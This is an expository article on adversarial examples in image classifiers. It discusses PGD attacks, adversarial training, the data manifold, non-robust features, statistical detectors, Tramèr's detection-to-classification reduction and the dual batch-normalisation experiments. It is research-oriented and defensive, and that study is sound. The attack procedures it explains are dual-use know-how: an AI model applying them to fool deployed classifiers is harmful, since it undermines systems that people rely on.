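# Natural and adversarial examples: separate distributions, robust features, and the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness

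## What are adversarial examples, and what could "separate distributions" mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong, without changing its true label. Most research concerns images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces the phenomenon with the example of a network that correctly names the animal in a photograph of a panda but gives a different answer for a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a standard image classifier that gets 94.78% of ordinary test images right but none right under attack. They judge that, after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

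Researchers disagree about why this happens. A common explanation is that natural and adversarial images come from different distributions, so a network fails on adversarial images because it never trained on anything like them. But "different distributions" could mean at least three things, each with different consequences for whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in deep networks. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and they always found one that was hard to see. Their best-known pictures made AlexNet, an early image network, label unrelated photographs "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, even ones trained on separate data. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that such images sit in low-probability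 "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, that networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny pixel changes that push the output the same way add up to a large change. They also compared such networks to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake at points that have low probability under the data distribution. These papers offer some support to both sides of the later dispute. Transfer between networks suggests that the perturbations reflect something in the data, while the remarks about low probability suggest that the altered images fall outside the data distribution.

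### Classifiers, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The data distribution 𝒟 is the probability distribution over pairs of an image x and its label y. A natural image, which some papers call a "clean image", is an image drawn from 𝒟 and left unmodified.

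An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, while the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

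Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the same images. Spread evenly, that budget allows little more than 2 steps per value, but the attacker could also use all of it to shift a single value by half its range.

Neither norm matches human perception very well. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the ℓ∞ norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since it assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to the same change across the whole picture. The budget also has to be small enough that the true label still applies. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey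 square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

Standard accuracy is the share of natural test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Because leaving an image unchanged counts as an allowed perturbation, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still gets right. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist.

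### Attacking a network and training against the attack

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. An attack holds the network fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The most widely used method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start at the natural image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
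2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each of the image's numbers, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value or has left the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

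where Π is the projection. A single step of size ε from the natural image is the older "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead.

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that exist, which makes a weak defence look robust. For example, if a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are self-adjusting versions of PGD and two are other kinds of attack. On more than 50 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported in nearly every case, often by more than 10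 percentage points.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on natural images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼𝒟 [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the network on the altered images with their original labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, but when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient methods seldom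 miss an altered image with a much higher loss.

With ordinary training, their wide network classified 95.2% of natural images correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of natural images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Adversarial training gave the network robustness it had lacked, but lowered its accuracy on natural images by about eight points. Whether such a drop is unavoidable depends a good deal on what the perturbations exploit.

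### The data manifold

Almost every point in the space of 3,072 numbers is meaningless static. Many researchers assume that natural images occupy a thin, low-dimensional set within that space, called the data manifold. The manifold is like a sheet of paper hanging in a room. Two numbers locate a point on the sheet, but locating a point in the room takes a third, because it can also lie off the sheet, in a direction that no line drawn on the paper follows.

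*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) gives a more concrete example. In a standard set of handwritten characters, certain background pixels have the same value in every image. Changing one of them produces an image that has zero probability under the data distribution, and so is off-manifold, even though anyone can still read the letter. Nobody knows the exact shape of the manifold for photographs, but it seems to have few dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues report one estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways.

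### Three claims in one phrase

An attack changes each natural image x to x + δ(x), so applying it to the whole of 𝒟 produces a second distribution. The statistical claim is that the two distributions differ. This alone is close to trivial, since brightening every photograph by one step would also produce a different distribution. The claim becomes interesting when the difference is large enough to affect how a network should handle the images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, proposed this stronger form as the "two-domain hypothesis". They wanted to explain the surprising finding that removing natural images from adversarial training raised a network's robust accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2%. They then gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals by their average and spread. The two sets of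 layers ended up with clearly different values, which Xie and Yuille took as further support.

The second distribution also depends on the network under attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on four versions of the same CIFAR-10 test images, using the same seven-step attack and budget wherever there was an attack:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural | 87.3% |
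| Attacked using a copy trained only on natural images | 86.0% |
| Attacked using an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| Attacked using the network itself | 50.0% |

Images built to fool the naturally trained copy barely lowered this network's accuracy. So each combination of network, attack and perturbation limit has its own distribution of adversarial images.

The **geometric claim** is that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images. In an early version by Tanay and Griffin, the boundary between two classes can separate natural images well and still extend off the manifold, running close to the data. A short step off the manifold then crosses the boundary. Random noise seldom does, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction hardly ever points at the boundary.

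*GeoDetect* (2026) applies this idea to models that place images and text in a shared internal space. It finds that adversarial images put more weight on directions in that space that natural images rarely use. This result does not establish where the images lie in pixel space.

If attacked images lie entirely off the manifold, the two distributions must differ. But they can also differ when the images stay on it. An attack that removed the tail from every handwritten 8 would make tailless 8s more common, but those images would still be on the manifold because people do write 8s that way.

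The **claim about meaning** is that the perturbation contains no pattern that predicts labels in natural data, and is just noise that happens to change the network's output. Ilyas and colleagues disagree. They argue that networks learn faint patterns that do predict the label, but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, sets out two possible worlds, as the Ilyas group had described them to him. In the "bug" world, classifiers behave badly away from the natural distribution, and the perturbations have nothing to do with the data. In the "feature" world, the perturbations stay on-distribution and contain features of the target class. Nakkiran argues that both kinds of adversarial example exist. But each world combines a claim about whether adversarial examples lie on the natural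 distribution with a claim about whether the perturbations contain features of the target class, and one can be true without the other.

### A cat with a dog's corner

Suppose a camera quirk makes one corner pixel 2 steps brighter than mid-grey in every cat photograph in a collection and 2 steps darker in every dog photograph. Let s be +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for a dog's, and let t be the corner pixel's brightness relative to mid-grey, either +2 or −2. Both s and t predict the label perfectly, so ordinary training does not discourage using either. Suppose it produces a classifier that computes s + t and answers "cat" when the total is positive.

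A natural cat scores 1 + 2 = 3. An attacker has a budget of 4 steps, which we assume is too small to change the animal's shape. The attacker darkens the corner from +2 to −2, so the score becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the classifier outputs "dog".

The statistical claim holds because cats with dark corners are absent before the attack and common after it. The geometric claim holds because no natural photograph combines a cat with a dark corner. But the claim about meaning fails, because in natural photographs a dark corner is a perfect sign of a dog. To check this, we can give each photograph a random label, cat or dog, set the corner to match, and train a new classifier on the result. Only the corner now predicts the label, so the classifier learns to use it, and it then classifies every natural photograph correctly. Ilyas and colleagues ran a test of this kind on real images. They also note that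 earlier theoretical work used the same device, a faint added signal that encodes the true label.

Suppose instead that the corner is exactly mid-grey, t = 0, in every natural photograph. Training never corrects the weight on a number that is always zero, so the classifier keeps its random starting weight. If that weight is 0.5 and the attacker moves the corner to −4, a cat's score falls to 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier again answers "dog". The image has again moved 4 steps off the manifold, but this time the corner doesn't predict the label in natural data. A classifier that learned to use only the corner would have to guess on every natural photograph.

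Distance from the manifold alone cannot distinguish the two cases. An adversarial example can be off the manifold and still carry features, so evidence for either claim does not refute the other. Tanay and Griffin really disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about the role of overfitting. Tanay and Griffin trace strong adversarial examples to overfitting, in which the boundary tilts along directions where the data hardly vary, and they expect proper regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) to prevent these examples. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the perturbations carry information that holds up on new images, which overfitting alone would not supply.

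### What this means for the cost of robustness

When the corner is meaningless, setting the stray weight to zero makes the classifier right on every photograph, attacked or not. If adversarial examples are mostly of this type, a loss of accuracy from robust training points to poor training methods, and better ones could remove it. The two-domain hypothesis also offers hope of reducing the loss, because some of it might come from processing two kinds of image with a network tuned for one.

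An informative corner need not create a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness either, so long as the shape is always clear. A tradeoff appears when some pictures lack robust evidence. Suppose that one photograph in ten is too blurred to show any shape, and that half of the blurred ones are cats. A classifier that uses the corner only for blurred pictures has 100% standard accuracy, but the attacker can change its answer on all of them, which leaves 90% robust accuracy. A classifier that ignores the corner and labels every blurred picture a cat scores 95% on both. No classifier can have 100% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, because a blurred cat and a blurred dog are only 4 steps apart, and any classifier that resists the attack on one must misclassify the other.

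One could fairly object that, in the last case, a blurred cat with a darkened corner is identical to a natural blurred dog, so perhaps its true label has changed and the classifier has made no mistake. Stutz and colleagues raise this objection to a well-known theoretical argument for the tradeoff, and their definition of on-manifold adversarial examples requires the original label to remain the most probable. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that robust training always reduces accuracy. In their mathematical model, it can prevent a network from learning the most accurate classifier, but they also describe a very similar setting where ordinary training yields a fragile classifier and robust training yields one that is perfectly accurate and robust.

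Toy examples cannot show which of these cases real photographs resemble, because that is a question about data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable when the data spread out in certain ways, and other proofs that they are avoidable when each class is sufficiently localised. It treats which description fits natural images as an open question.

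## Can natural and adversarial images be told apart by their statistics?

Statistical tests can usually tell natural images from adversarial ones when the attack and the network are both fixed. Researchers have built many such tests, and Xie and Yuille cited several in support of the two-domain hypothesis. A difference in distribution matters little by itself. It matters more whether an attacker can avoid producing it, and whether it explains why one network struggles to learn from both kinds of image.

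### Comparing whole samples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied a two-sample test, which starts from the hypothesis that two sets of inputs come from the same distribution and looks for evidence against it. Their measure was the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(X₁, X₂) = max over f of [ mean of f on X₁ − mean of f on X₂ ].

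Here f ranges over a large family of smooth functions, so the MMD is high if any function in the family has clearly different averages on the two sets. Even samples from the same distribution differ somewhat by chance, so Grosse and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times to estimate how high the MMD gets when the distributions are the same. They rejected the hypothesis that the distributions are the same if, under that hypothesis, an MMD at least as high as the observed one had a probability below 5%.

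On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, an attack counted as confidently detected if the test rejected the hypothesis in all 200 trials. Fifty images were enough to detect the fast gradient sign method, while an attack that changed about 16 to 20 pixels per image took 100. Even 500 images were too few for an attack on a decision tree that changed one pixel on average. On unmodified test images, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

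The fast-gradient attack was easy to detect because its budget was 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost nine times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The MMD also rises for changes that have nothing to do with attacks. It was 0.105 between training and test images. A weaker fast-gradient attack (budget 0.07) raised it to 0.281, but mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306 and blurring them to 1.021. A high MMD therefore shows that the images have changed, but not whether the change would fool a network.

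Grosse and colleagues also argue that because a network is accurate on its training distribution and inaccurate on adversarial examples, the two distributions must differ, and a good enough test will detect the difference given enough data. This argument holds for images together with their labels, but not for images alone, which are all a detector is given. In the previous section's example, half the blurred photographs are cats and half are dogs, and they differ only in one corner pixel. An attacker who switches that pixel in every photograph turns each blurred cat into the image of a blurred dog, and each blurred dog into the image of a blurred cat. The network now gets every blurred picture wrong, but the collection of images is unchanged, so no test on the images alone could detect the attack.

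### Detecting single images

A two-sample test needs a batch of suspicious inputs and cannot identify which ones are adversarial. To detect adversarial images individually, Grosse and colleagues added an output class to the network and trained it to put adversarial examples there. On MNIST, the network assigned more than 99.7% of fast-gradient examples to this class, and about 84% of those from the attack that changes few pixels. Standard accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. But they note that other researchers had already beaten the method with a stronger kind of attack.

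Other detectors measure geometry. The local intrinsic dimension of a set of points describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows as one looks further from a given point. On a sheet of paper, doubling the radius takes in about four times as many neighbours, which indicates two dimensions. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many, which indicates three. One common estimate uses the distances T₁ < T₂ < … < Tₖ from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

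d = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹.

If most of the neighbours lie at distances close to Tₖ, the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is high. In 2018 Ma and colleagues applied this idea to the signals in a network's hidden layers. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) summarises their results, reporting that adversarial examples consistently had a higher local dimension in those layers than natural images, and that a detector based on this difference performed strongly.

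Razmjoo and colleagues looked instead for a difference in the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. Their detector adds the gradient for the image under test to the gradients for a reference set of natural images, then estimates the dimension of the enlarged set. It flags the image if the estimate falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values that 1,000 held-out natural images produce. On CIFAR-10, it caught 92.7% to 100% of adversarial examples from five attacks, compared with 77.9% to 86.9% for the best earlier detector in their comparison. On a set of larger everyday photographs, the new detector caught 85.4% to 95.3%.

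These rates look better than they are. With thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles, the detector should also flag about one natural image in five, a cost that the CIFAR-10 results leave out. A more serious problem is that the method computes the gradient using the true label. For the weights W of the last layer, which Razmjoo and colleagues used, the gradient is

∂L/∂W = (p − e) hᵀ,

where p lists the probabilities that the network gives to each class, e has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and h holds the signals entering the layer. When the network is confident and right, p is close to e and the gradient nearly vanishes. When an attack has succeeded, the gradient is large. Much of what the detector measures could therefore be whether the network's answer was correct, and anyone who had the true label could check that directly. Razmjoo and colleagues also say that they tested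 mainly attacks that took no account of the detector.

Because of that last limitation, many detectors that worked against ordinary attacks failed once the attacker took them into account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of these detectors and concluded that properties once thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them. Researchers still propose statistical detectors, including *USAD* (2026).

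### What a reliable detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) explains why those failures should have been expected. It proves that a detector that withstands every attack within a budget ε could be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than robust classification.

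Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a natural image x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects. (Rejecting x itself counts as a mistake, otherwise a detector could succeed by rejecting everything.) Now suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier works like this:

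1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the label that the detector gives to that image.

The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another image x′ first, but x′ and x are both within ε/2 of x̂, so x′ is within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

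The construction is not a practical defence, because searching every image within a given distance of x̂ is infeasible when the detector is a deep network. But the new classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing time does. If so, a detector with results far beyond those of the best robust classifiers would also be a breakthrough in classification, unless its results are wrong.

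Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, comparing each claim at ε with the best classifiers of the time at ε/2. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. A few of them show the scale of the discrepancy:

| Detector | Data and norm | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best robust classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, extra class | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
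| Ma and colleagues, local dimension | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues, generative classifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

The detector of Li and colleagues is one of several that estimate how probable an image is under a model of each class, which is perhaps the most direct way to test whether adversarial images are unlikely under the natural distribution. It performs no better than the others. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against a fixed list of attacks, and their designers then assumed they were robust in general. A more recent detector was tested against attacks designed for it, but the test allowed changes larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. With changes that large, an attacker can turn one digit into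 another, so the evaluation must have missed successful attacks.

Among methods with a mathematical guarantee, whose results can't be overstated, detectors reach nearly the same robust accuracy as classifiers facing perturbations half as large. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a guaranteed classifier that reaches 39% at 4/255 with a guaranteed detector that reaches 37% at 8/255.

Tramèr's reduction gives no reason to disbelieve the results of Razmjoo and colleagues. At their largest CIFAR-10 budget, about 8/255, the detector missed 1.6% of attacks, and it is expected to reject 20% of natural images. The implied robust accuracy at 4/255 is therefore about 78%, minus the network's error rate without an attack. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. The main reason to discount the results is still the reliance on true labels.

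Natural and adversarial images can still have different distributions, and a detector that reliably catches one attack is good evidence that they do for that attack. But nobody has found a statistical trace that every successful attack must leave, and Tramèr's proof implies that finding one would be roughly as hard as making classifiers robust.

### Giving each kind of image its own normalisation

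The two-domain hypothesis does not need a detector that works against every attacker. It concerns training, where the trainer generates the adversarial images and knows which they are. Xie and Yuille's explanation for the harm done by mixing in natural images relied on batch normalisation, a step that many image networks repeat after each layer. A network's internal signals come in channels, each responding to some pattern in the image. For each channel, batch normalisation computes

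x̂ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β.

The batch statistics are the mean μ and standard deviation σ, which the network computes from the current batch of images. It also keeps a running average of them for use after training. The scale γ and shift β are instead parameters that training adjusts like any other weight.

Normalising natural and adversarial images together could cause trouble. Suppose a channel has mean 0 on natural images and mean 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of both has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. After normalisation, the natural images have mean −0.71 and the adversarial ones +0.71, and neither group has the intended mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Both would if each group were normalised with its own statistics.

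Xie and Yuille tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a 2,000-step attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255. They trained a network on equal parts natural and adversarial images, with separate normalisation layers for each kind. Using its adversarial layers, the network reached 38.3% robust accuracy, almost matching the 39.2% from training on adversarial images alone. Using its natural layers, it classified 79.3% of natural images correctly, slightly more than the 78.9% of an ordinary network.

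Another experiment by Xie and Yuille suggests that natural and adversarial images have a lot in common. They took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalisation layers on natural ones. Accuracy on natural images rose from 62.3% to 73%, so the filters learned from adversarial images also worked for natural images. But when they retrained the normalisation layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, its robust accuracy was 0%.

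Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, instead used this design to make networks more accurate on natural images. Their method, AdvProp, creates an adversarial version of each natural batch by attacking the network through an auxiliary set of normalisation layers. It then passes the natural batch through the main layers and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones, adds the two losses, and updates the shared weights. After training, it discards the auxiliary layers.

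Xie and colleagues used EfficientNets, a family of image networks that range in size from B0 to B7, and limited perturbations to a small 4/255 in the main experiments. Training only on adversarial images lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the medium-sized B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%, and they attributed the drop to a mismatch between the distributions. AdvProp raised the accuracy of B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%, and that of a still larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%. Training on adversarial images can therefore improve accuracy on natural ones, which suggests that adversarial images contain more than noise.

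How much the second set of layers helps depends on the network. With ordinary mixed training, which uses one set, B7 reached 85.1%, and the second set added only 0.1 points. For B0 it added 0.9 points. Mixed training lowered the accuracy of ResNets, an older family, while AdvProp raised it. For ResNet-152, the changes were a loss of 2.0 points and a gain of 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks can find one representation that suits both distributions. They also found that on harder test sets, such as photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, AdvProp beat ordinary mixed training by several points even with B7.

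Xie and colleagues gave a third set of layers to natural images that standard data augmentation had rotated, sheared or otherwise altered. Small networks improved again, with B0's accuracy rising from 77.6% to 77.9%. If separate layers also help with images altered in these ways, the improvement from AdvProp does not show that adversarial images are unusually far from natural ones.

### Statistics or learned parameters?

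A second normalisation layer gives adversarial images their own μ and σ, and also their own γ and β. The argument about mixed statistics supports only the separate μ and σ. The separate γ and β give the network a few parameters it can use to behave differently on each kind of image, whatever the reason.

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) separated the effect of batch statistics from that of the learned scale and shift. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, using the same batch statistics for all images but a separate scale and shift for natural and adversarial ones. Robust accuracy was above 34%, matching that of fully separate normalization layers. It collapsed when the two kinds of image also shared the scale and shift.

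Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, ran the test in both directions on CIFAR-10, with a smaller ResNet-18. They trained on equal parts natural and adversarial images, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Where the network had separate components, the figures are for those used with adversarial images:

| What each kind of image has to itself | Standard accuracy, ε = 16/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
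|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one shared layer) | 93.70% | 0.48% | 7.03% |
| Statistics, scale and shift (two layers) | 61.84% | 23.14% | 46.19% |
| Scale and shift only | 60.02% | 23.43% | 44.63% |
| Statistics only | 55.91% | 10.64% | 42.96% |

At the larger budget, a separate scale and shift recover all the benefit of two layers, while separate statistics recover less than half. At the smaller budget, either change alone recovers nearly all of it. Separate statistics therefore help, but they are less valuable at the larger budget, which fits poorly with the two-domain hypothesis. A larger budget should push adversarial images further from natural ones, as Xie and Yuille suggested, and so make separate statistics more valuable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training at 16/255. They may be right, but the statistics would still not be the main obstacle.

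They also swapped the statistics during training, so that the network normalised adversarial images with the mean and spread of natural ones, and vice versa. Robust accuracy at 16/255 barely changed, at 22.40% with the swap and 22.51% without it. If wrong statistics were the problem, the swap should have severely hurt performance.

The 0.48% in the first row would have been easy to miss, because under a 10-step PGD attack the same network had 29.86% robust accuracy, close to the 31.67% of the network with two layers. It had apparently learned to defeat the weak attack used in training without becoming robust. This matters for the earlier work too, because a weak attack can make a shared layer look adequate when it is not.

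### The flaw in the plots, and a comparison with noise

Xie and Yuille's other evidence was the gap between the two sets of layers, which they showed by plotting the running means and variances for 20 channels. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two sets of values came, in effect, from different networks, because a signal reaching a given layer has already passed through earlier layers that use separate scales and shifts for natural and adversarial images. Suppose an earlier layer multiplies a channel by 1 on the natural route and by 2 on the adversarial route. A single photograph sent down both routes would then produce signals twice as large on the adversarial route, and the plot would show a gap even though the image was the same.

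Sending both kinds of image down the same route fixes this problem. When Zhang and colleagues did so, the statistics for natural and adversarial images were almost the same in every layer. The large gap returned when they sent the same images down different routes, so the earlier plots had mostly shown a difference in learned parameters.

The finished network's robustness also depends on the scale and shift parameters. At 8/255, the adversarial scale and shift gave 46.19% robust accuracy with statistics from adversarial images and 46.55% with statistics recomputed from natural images, so the kind of image made almost no difference. The natural scale and shift gave 0% with either. The statistics do have to be computed on the same route as the scale and shift, since using the adversarial scale and shift with the stored statistics from the natural layers cut robust accuracy to 9.16%.

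Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of random noise and adversarial attacks on a network trained only on natural images, with 94.0% standard accuracy. Noise of size 16/255 lowered its accuracy to 86.6%, and an attack of the same size lowered it to zero. They then compared the batch statistics for natural images with those for each altered set, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. The two distances were not significantly different. By this measure, adversarial images are about as far from the natural distribution as slightly noisy ones, so the distance does not explain why the attack lowers accuracy so much more.

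This comparison uses only the mean and spread of each channel, so it can miss large differences between the distributions. In the example of cats with a bright corner and dogs with a dark one, an attacker who swaps the corners makes the classifier wrong on every picture but leaves the pixel's mean and variance unchanged, if the two animals are equally common. The swap reverses which shape goes with which corner, and separate averages for each channel cannot detect that. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a strong case against Xie and Yuille's mechanism, in which mixed images spoil the estimates of μ and σ, but a weaker case for the broader claim that the two distributions are close.

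### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training gives a network two tasks, accuracy on natural images and robustness, rather than two domains. On this view, the tasks compete for the same weights, and reserving some parameters for each task will ease the conflict, whether or not those parameters are in normalisation layers.

In one test, natural and adversarial images shared every layer, including normalisation, except the final one, which turns signals into an answer. At 16/255, the final layer for adversarial images had 60.72% standard accuracy and 16.50% robust accuracy, while the one for natural images had 91.43% and 1.30%. This is the same split between accuracy and robustness as with two normalisation layers, although the robust half is weaker here.

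In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a single network with no separate components for natural and adversarial images. They added a penalty to the loss whenever the network's output for an adversarial image differed from its output for the natural original. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly higher than with two layers, but standard accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%. With this penalty, the network became more robust even though it used one set of batch statistics measured on a mixture of both kinds of image.

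The two-task hypothesis is less specific than the one it replaces. It predicts that almost any reserved parameters will help, which makes it hard to refute, and it does not explain why the tasks conflict. They may conflict because natural images contain non-robust features, which would help a network with the first task but hurt it on the second. The conflict could also come from limited capacity or poor optimisation. The normalisation experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

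### Networks without batch statistics

A network that never computes statistics across a batch is a cleaner test of the original mechanism, because mixing natural and adversarial images in a batch cannot distort its estimates. Xie and Yuille built one by replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes a mean and spread within each image. Mixed training then gave 39.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, which they took as support for the mechanism.

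Rebuffi and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit. Their ResNet-50 with shared group normalisation lost almost all its robustness by the end of mixed training, as did one with layer normalisation, which also treats each image separately. Giving natural and adversarial images separate scales and shifts restored the robustness in both cases. They attribute the disagreement to the choice of attack. Xie and Yuille's attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so it could have missed weaknesses that Rebuffi and colleagues' stronger attack exposed.

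The same thing happened in a vision transformer, a design that cuts an image into patches and processes them together with an extra "classification token", a short list of learned numbers. Transformers of this kind use no batch statistics. On ImageNet at 4/255, Rebuffi and colleagues found:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
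| Both, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both, two tokens: natural token in use | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both, two tokens: adversarial token in use | 77.69% | 49.87% |

The second token adds only 768 numbers to a network of 86 million, yet switching between the tokens turns one kind of classifier into the other. This network has no batch normalisation, but mixed training still fails in it, and the second token fixes the problem without changing the normalisation. Bad estimates of batch statistics therefore cannot be the general explanation for why training on both kinds of image goes wrong.

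Some researchers still defend that explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed every normalisation layer from a ResNet-50 and trained it on both kinds of image at 8/255. It reached 74.06% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 9.36% robust accuracy under a shortened AutoAttack, compared with 59.28% and 6.23% for the same training with batch normalisation. But Rebuffi and colleagues report that the method does worse against stronger attacks, and an improvement from removing a component does not show which of its effects was harmful. Wang and colleagues also plot batch statistics to show that the distributions differ, but these statistics come from two separately trained networks. All the weights differ between the two networks, so the plot has the earlier flaw in a more severe form.

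### Choosing a route at test time

Using two sets of layers does not by itself remove the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, because it puts two classifiers in one network and someone has to choose between them for each image. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at 16/255, the natural layers gave 94.18% standard accuracy and no robustness, while the adversarial layers gave 61.84% standard accuracy and 23.14% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues show that blending the two tokens in any proportion moves the network smoothly between these extremes, but still gives up some of one kind of accuracy for the other.

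If a detector sent each image to either the natural or the adversarial layers to get both accuracy and robustness, security would depend entirely on the detector. The natural layers have no robustness, so an attacker would only need an altered image that fools them and that the detector classifies as natural. Tramèr's result applies fully to such a detector.

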